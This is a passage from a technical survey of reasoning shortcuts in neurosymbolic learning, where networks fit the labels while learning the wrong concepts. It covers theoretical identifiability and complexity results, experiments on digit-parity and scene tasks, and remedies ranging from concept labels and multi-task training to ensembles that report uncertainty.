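The "next number" task passes the test even if the rule can be any truth table. If a network assigned the same number to images of 3 and 7, the rule would receive identical inputs for the pairs (3,4) and (7,4), but only the first pair is a case of "next number". The same argument works for any two digits, so only one-to-one assignments of numbers to digits fit. There are 10! = 3,628,800 of these, each with exactly one rule that undoes it, and all of them count as renamings. Background knowledge about succ, with only its direction left open, reduces them to two.

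The argument needs every pair of digits when the rule can be any truth table. If the training data lacked only the pair (9,0), a learner could have perfectly correct concepts and a rule in which 0 comes after 9, and this joint shortcut would fit the data just as well. In general, if a possible combination of true concepts is missing, the rule's answer for it could be anything. Full coverage is realistic for two digits but not for a street scene with 30 binary concepts, which has about a billion combinations. Learners that build general clauses need less coverage because they can't freely change the answer for a single pair. If they can choose only between the two directions of succ, the nine consecutive pairs are enough to narrow the solutions to two.

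The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it gives no guarantee for a model that gets 98% of the labels right. Even when a task admits shortcuts, a trained model may not learn one. Experiments are needed to determine how often trained models learn shortcuts and what reduces them.

### Symmetries, and the cost of checking

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) examine when a fixed set of rules allows only one assignment of concepts. They consider only one-to-one assignments, which excludes merged concepts. They trace the remaining shortcuts to symmetries, which are ways of rearranging the concepts that leave the rules satisfied.

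One kind of symmetry arises when the rules fall into unconnected groups. Suppose four outputs stand for the numbers 0 to 3, and the only rules are that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two add up to 3. Both rules still hold if we swap the numbers within either pair or exchange the numbers between the two pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid assignments.

One test for shortcuts is to swap two concepts and check whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task free of shortcuts always passes this test, meaning that no swap turns one valid assignment into another, but a task that passes can still have shortcuts. Their counterexample has three outputs arranged in a circle, where each must be one more than the last and 0 follows 2. The assignments (0,1,2), (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) all satisfy the rules, but no single swap turns one into another because the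 shortcut is a rotation, which moves all three numbers at once.

The same is true of digits. If 0 followed 9, "next number" with a fixed rule would allow ten readings instead of one, because all the digits could be shifted around the circle by the same amount. The ordinary number line prevents this because it has two ends. But if the labels indicated only whether two digits are neighbours, replacing each digit n with 9 − n would be a reasoning shortcut even with a fixed rule, because neighbours remain neighbours when the line is reversed. The swap test would not detect this shortcut, because the reversal consists of five swaps made together.

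Takemura and colleagues also show that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed shortcut, but no method can always determine quickly whether one exists, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They further show that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard, and that finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them is NP-hard.

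These are worst-case results, so checking individual tasks can still be useful. Takemura and colleagues ran a constraint solver on eight benchmark tasks to search for alternative assignments. This check is done before training and needs only the rules and the intended assignment. Frameworks that learn their rules are harder to check this way, because the solver would have to search over every rule the system might learn as well as every assignment.

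### Two sources of mismatch

In all the examples with images, a neural predicate was true of the wrong things. A written definition can also fail to match the intended concept, with no neural network involved. Suppose a learner has to define "grandparent" and the training families record fathers but no mothers. It may produce this:

```
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
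```

This program is correct on every training example, so nothing leads a learner that favours short programs to add a clause for mothers. A person who knows what the task is about might well call inv "parent". The system's facts about fathers are all true, but its definition matches the concept "parent" only on the training data, not in cases that depend on mothers.

Each of the two links from X to Z can be a father, a mother or neither, which gives nine combinations. Examples from families without mothers cover four of these and leave the other five undetermined, so 32 truth tables fit the examples, only one of which is correct.

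A person can find this second kind of mismatch by reading the clause for inv, which leaves out mothers, but reading the clauses can't reveal that a network treats a 3 as a 6. The theorems also differ in which of the two mismatches they rule out, as the table shows. "Yes" means that a perfectly fitted model can't have the mismatch if the task meets the result's conditions.

| Mismatch | Results for a fixed rule | Theorem for a learned rule |
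|---|---|---|
| The network assigns the wrong concepts to inputs like those in training | yes | yes, except for renamings |
| The learned rule is wrong for combinations missing from training | not applicable, because people supply the rule | yes |
| An invented predicate inside a correct rule means something unexpected | not applicable | no |

The family example falls in the second row. Its missing combinations allow joint shortcuts, which violates the theorem's condition, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover this example.

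The last row matters most for predicate invention. Bortolotti and colleagues represent the rule only as a table that maps concepts to labels. ∂ILP's two programs for "less than" have the same table, so the theorem can't distinguish them, although pred2 means "less than" in one and depends on the left-hand picture in the other. Even a perfect guarantee about the digits and the final answer would not determine what pred2 means.

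The theory also has a gap for recursive programs, because it assumes a fixed, finite list of concepts. In a network of four points, any point reachable from a different point is at most three edges away from it. A program with separate clauses for paths of one, two and three edges therefore gives the same answer as the recursive definition of reachable for every pair of different points. A proof that training on four-point networks determines the rule would apply equally to both programs, even though they disagree on a five-point network where one point is four edges away from another.

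## Measurements of concept mismatch, and tests of remedies

Researchers measure how often trained models learn shortcuts by using data where they know the true concepts behind every input. They withhold these concepts during training, then compare them with the concepts the model learned.

### Scoring the concepts and the rule

To name the outputs of a model that learned without concept labels, Bortolotti and colleagues calculate how strongly each output correlates with each true concept value, then use a standard matching algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Like the theory, this measure does not penalize renamings, so ∂ILP's 9 − n reading would get a perfect score.

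The concept score is an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), averaged over the concepts. For each concept, precision P is the share of inputs labeled with the concept that actually have it, and recall R is the share of inputs with the concept that the network labels correctly. To score the learned rule, the researchers feed it the true concepts, translated by the same pairing, and compare its answers with the correct ones. They also measure concept collapse, the share of available outputs that the network never uses.

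Suppose a network is meant to tell ten digits apart but outputs A for every odd digit and B for every even one. The algorithm can pair A with only one odd digit, say 3, which then has a precision of 1/5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. One even digit also scores 0.33 and the other eight digits score 0, so the average F1 is 0.07. Concept collapse is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

### What the trained models learned

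Bortolotti and colleagues compared six models on pairs of handwritten digits, using 42,000 training examples and five runs per model. One task was to give the sum of the two digits, and the other was to judge whether the sum was odd or even. Every model applied the same network to each digit separately.

The sum task is a control because it allows no shortcuts. If the rule is fixed, two images of the digit n must add up to 2n, so the network has to classify each as n. If the system also learns the rule, the network can rename the digits but can't merge any of them. For example, it can't merge 3 with 7, because 3 + 0 and 7 + 0 need different answers.

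DeepProbLog receives the correct rule, and the other five models learn theirs. The concept bottleneck model computes its answer from weighted pairs of digits. SENN, a self-explaining neural network, also has to reconstruct the image. Deep Symbolic Learning fills in a truth table. The last two rows are a probabilistic version of Deep Symbolic Learning and an ensemble built on that version. All scores except collapse are F1 scores.

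| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Parity: answers | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule | Parity: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | supplied | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Probabilistic version | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
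| Ensemble | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

On the parity task, nearly all the answers are correct even though most of the concepts are wrong. Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic version have exactly the same concept score and collapse as the hypothetical network that outputs only A and B, so they almost certainly learned "odd" and "even" instead of the ten digits.

The rule scores are harder to interpret. A network with two outputs uses only four of the 100 entries in the rule's truth table, and training never changes the other 96. The rule score tests all 100, so a score near 0.5 is what guessing would give. The rule may still be correct for the two concepts the network uses, and a low rule score mostly reflects the same problem as the poor concept results.

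In a third task, models sorted computer-generated scenes of two to four objects into three classes. One class requires a large cube and a large cylinder. All three models scored 0.99 on answers but between 0.19 and 0.25 on concepts. The two models that learned their rules scored 0.01 on those rules when tested on 100 random combinations of concepts.

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that joint shortcuts are very frequent. Their results support this for tasks that allow many shortcuts, as two of their three tasks do, but do not show how many practical tasks are like this.

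The concept bottleneck model's training error normally includes a small term that encourages the model to use all its outputs. Without that term, the model still scored 0.98 on sums in the control task, but its concept score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and its rule score from 1.00 to 0.37. The task has no shortcuts, but the theorem only covers models that fit the data perfectly, and this one did not.

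### Combinations missing from training

Testing a model on new combinations of concepts can reveal a mismatch without matching its concepts to names. Bortolotti and colleagues trained the concept bottleneck model on the biased version of the parity task, which leaves out (even, odd) pairs, and then tested it on those pairs. Its answer score fell from 0.99 to 0.01. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model had learned something systematic that fails on these pairs, as the subtraction shortcut does.

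Training the rule directly on true concepts and answers left the score at 0.01. Giving the network labels for every digit raised it to 0.40, and doing both raised it to 0.97. Even then, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the unseen combinations, and results varied widely between runs.

### Labels for some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some training examples and penalise the network when it predicts them wrongly. Marconato and colleagues tabulate published results, mostly for systems with a fixed rule. According to their table, this remedy prevents all shortcuts on digit arithmetic and two sets of artificial scenes, but not on a driving dataset.

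Labelling only a few concepts may not help. On the biased parity task, the same model had a concept score of 0.07 with two of the ten digits labelled and 0.08 with none. The labelled digits were probably 3 and 4, which come first in the order that Bortolotti and colleagues give. A network can satisfy those labels by calling every odd digit 3 and every even digit 4. Labelling two odd digits would have been better, because the network could no longer treat all odd digits as the same. All the scores improved as the researchers labelled more digits.

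Labelling concepts takes people's time. In the worst case, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts, since it can fit the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. Processing each object separately avoids much of this labelling. Another way to reduce it is to label a few typical examples of each concept and have the network classify new inputs by their distance from these examples. Marconato and colleagues report that this removes as many deterministic shortcuts as full labelling does if the concepts form separate clusters, but it also failed on the driving data.

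### Labels from foundation models

A large pre-trained model could supply the labels instead. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on concept bottleneck models for images. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint of the same title (Debole, Passerini and colleagues).

Debole and colleagues first compared the labels from three vision-language models with the datasets' own annotations. On photographs of birds, the best model, Grounding DINO, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On photographs of celebrities, the best results were a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On simple computer-generated shapes, CLIP had the highest precision, only 0.32, and a recall of 0.30. They suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike the models' training data, since the models had surely learned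 the words for colours and shapes.

They then trained classifiers on these labels. In the shapes task, which was to detect a red pill, a classifier trained on CLIP's judgements scored 0.96 on answers and 0.31 on concepts, while one trained on the original annotations scored 0.99 on both. The concept score is the chance that the classifier ranks a picture with the concept above one without it. Random ranking gives 0.5, so an average of 0.31 over 42 concepts is oddly low even for poor labels, and the exact value needs caution. On the birds, where Grounding DINO's labels were good, the classifier trained on them scored 0.79 on concepts, not far below the 0.91 from the original annotations.

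Debole and colleagues also measured leakage, which occurs when a model's output for a concept carries information about the answer that the concept itself does not. They trained two simple classifiers to predict the answer from the concepts least related to it, one using the concepts' true values and the other using the model's outputs. Leakage is present if the second predicts better. On the celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict gender, leakage on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.41 with the original annotations and 0.92 with Grounding DINO's labels. When "pale skin" contributes to a prediction, the model's output for that concept may therefore partly encode other signs of gender.

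These vision-language models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably label more accurately. The bird result suggests that better labels lead to better concepts. A project that relies on such labels still has to check a sample by hand, because high accuracy on the final task is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

### Several tasks that share concepts

Training one network on several tasks at once leaves only the readings of its inputs that fit every task. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with two training pairs, (4,5) and (3,2), whose sums are 9 and 5. Reading the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 gives both sums correctly. If the network must also judge whether the first digit is larger, this reading fails because it turns (3,2) into (1,4), where the first digit is smaller. But reading the same digits as 1, 4, 3 and 6, which is also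 wrong, still gives the correct answers on both tasks.

They recommend combining the sum with the product instead, and state that only the correct reading then remains possible. That is not quite right for these two pairs. A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20, because the order of the digits doesn't affect their sum or product. Using all three tasks rules out the swap, because the sum and product determine which two digits are present and the comparison determines their order.

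Marconato and colleagues list multi-task training as preventing all shortcuts on digit arithmetic, but their table gives no results for it on the other kinds of data. Multi-task training needs no concept labels, but it requires collecting answers for every task, and as this example shows, it is easy to misjudge which tasks are enough.

### Reconstruction and contrastive training

Reconstruction, one of two remedies that need no extra labels, adds a second network that redraws the image from the concepts. If the first network labels both 3 and 5 as "4", the second lacks the information to draw the right digit. Reconstruction therefore penalises merged concepts, but it permits any one-to-one swap, because consistently labelling 3 as "5" and 5 as "3" loses no information.

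In the parity experiments, reconstruction improved neither the concepts nor the rule, possibly because the redrawing network also received a set of numbers meant to describe handwriting style. Those numbers could have carried the digit's identity too, in which case the concepts could still merge. Reconstruction also makes training slower and harder, and for a street scene it may need outlines of every object.

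Contrastive training shows the network altered copies of each image, such as cropped or blurred ones, and rewards it for assigning the same concepts to copies of one image and different concepts to different images. This method takes less computation than redrawing, but the alterations must not change the concept, as happens when a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9.

Bortolotti and colleagues found that contrastive training consistently reduced collapse but did not improve the concept or rule scores, even when combined with reconstruction and the term that encourages varied outputs. They call it the only remedy with even a partial benefit, but they must mean among the remedies that go beyond concept labels, because concept labels improved every score.

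Collapse can disappear while the concepts stay wrong, because the collapse measure counts an output as used even if the network produces it for only one image. A network can therefore use all ten outputs and still scatter images of 4 over several of them. SENN's results on parity fit this description, with a collapse of 0.01 and a concept score of 0.49.

### Restricting the rules

Restricting the rules a system can learn reduces the number of wrong pairs of concepts and rules that can fit the data. Bortolotti and colleagues leave clever restrictions of this kind to future work, but DeepProbLog is the extreme case, because it is given the correct rule. Its concept score on parity was 0.43, which is better than most of the models that learned their rules but less than half of a perfect score.

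A further remedy is to add facts that the task does not require. For the driving example, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that a light is never red and green at once. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights then breaks the rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light. Someone has to think of such a rule, and some tasks, such as addition, have none to add because their rules are already complete. Marconato and colleagues list no experimental results for this remedy.

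Language models may reduce the work of writing rules. *Auto-formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating English descriptions into logical formulas, across 18 tasks that included digit arithmetic, driving and sudoku. It scored each formula by counting the combinations of true and false values on which it agrees with an expert's formula. A formula is permissive if it accepts everything it should and more, and strict if it accepts only part of what it should.

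The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 score of 0.79 when the descriptions were detailed. With its best settings, it produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 were equivalent to the expert-written formulas. Two smaller models failed to produce a usable formula for six and seven tasks, respectively. Neural networks trained with the generated formulas predicted almost as well as those trained with the expert-written ones. The largest drop in predictive performance came from a strict formula that accepted only 2% of the valid combinations, while a permissive one that accepted 75% too many had little effect. The study tested only models with downloadable weights, so stronger models might do better.

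This work removes one source of error, badly written rules. It does not address whether a network's "red light" symbol corresponds to actual red lights, because the researchers supplied the name and meaning of every variable and left symbol recognition to later studies. The DeepProbLog results suggest that a mismatch would often remain even with a perfect formula.

### Models that report their uncertainty

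When no practical remedy removes a model's shortcuts, its confidence scores can at least show which concepts the data do not determine. Marconato and colleagues describe BEARS, a method that trains several networks to give correct answers while rewarding them for representing the concepts differently. One network may classify pedestrians as red lights and another may classify red lights as pedestrians, while all of them classify green lights the same way. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. Five to ten networks are enough in practice.

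A single ordinary network usually can't represent uncertainty between readings that fit the label equally well, because it assigns a probability to each concept independently. Suppose two images show a 1 and a 0, and the label says only that they differ. The readings (1,0) and (0,1) both fit, so each should get a probability of 0.5. To reflect this uncertainty, a network that treats the images independently has to give each image a 0.5 chance of being a 1. That puts 0.25 on each of the four combinations, including (0,0) and (1,1), so "different" gets a probability of 0.5 when it should get 1. Training penalises this error and pushes the network to choose one reading confidently, even though that reading may be wrong.

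NeSyDM, a newer method, uses a single network that fills in the concepts a few at a time, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that its confidence matches its accuracy at least as well as BEARS's does. They also report that asking people to label the concepts a model is least sure of reduces shortcuts with fewer labels.

The ensemble in the table above is a version of BEARS for learned rules. Its first network learns the concepts and the rule together, and the other networks learn new concepts for that same rule. Because the networks differ only in their concepts, comparing them does not reveal when the rule is wrong. The ensemble also had the lowest answer score on sums, 0.76, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to its design.

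### Invented predicates have no answer key

All these experiments use a list of concepts fixed in advance and inputs labeled with the concepts they contain. An invented predicate has no such labels, so someone must first propose what it means and then label cases of that concept, as Wang and colleagues did with photographs for "in the box" and "hand empty".

Choosing a predicate's meaning after seeing the results makes it too easy to find a good match by chance. Suppose a predicate's values on ten test cases are random, with true and false equally likely. The chance that it agrees with a given concept on all ten is 1 in 1,024. If a researcher or a language model compares it with 1,000 unrelated concepts, the chance that at least one agrees perfectly is about 62%. The proposed meaning therefore needs testing on new cases. Chance matches are less likely in Bortolotti and colleagues' work because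 it matches only ten outputs to ten digits, using thousands of images.

The comparison used for generated formulas would work well for an invented predicate with a written definition. For example, the inv defined only by father is a strict version of "parent", and a count over a real family tree would show how much the missing mothers matter. The comparison would not work for pred2 in ∂ILP's harder "less than" program, because pred2 has no fixed meaning to match.

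Some of these remedies suit invented predicates better than others. Labelling examples of a predicate requires knowing the concept beforehand, so the predicate is no longer invented. Reconstruction and contrastive training act on the network that processes the images, so they could help a neural predicate but would not change a definition such as inv. Templates and metarules already restrict the rules, but they can themselves produce odd predicates, such as the helper that means "bus or tram".

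Sharing a predicate among several tasks looks more promising, because it needs labels only for the tasks. A version of inv that omits mothers would fail if any task had an example that depended on a mother. The tasks would still determine only the parts of the predicate's meaning that affect their answers.

Comparing several trained models also requires no concept labels, and Marconato and colleagues suggest it as a test for shortcuts. If the models give the same answers but predict different concepts, the data have not determined the concepts. With invented predicates, it may be unclear what to compare. For example, either "plus two" or "odd" can be used to define the even numbers correctly, but no renaming makes the two predicates match.
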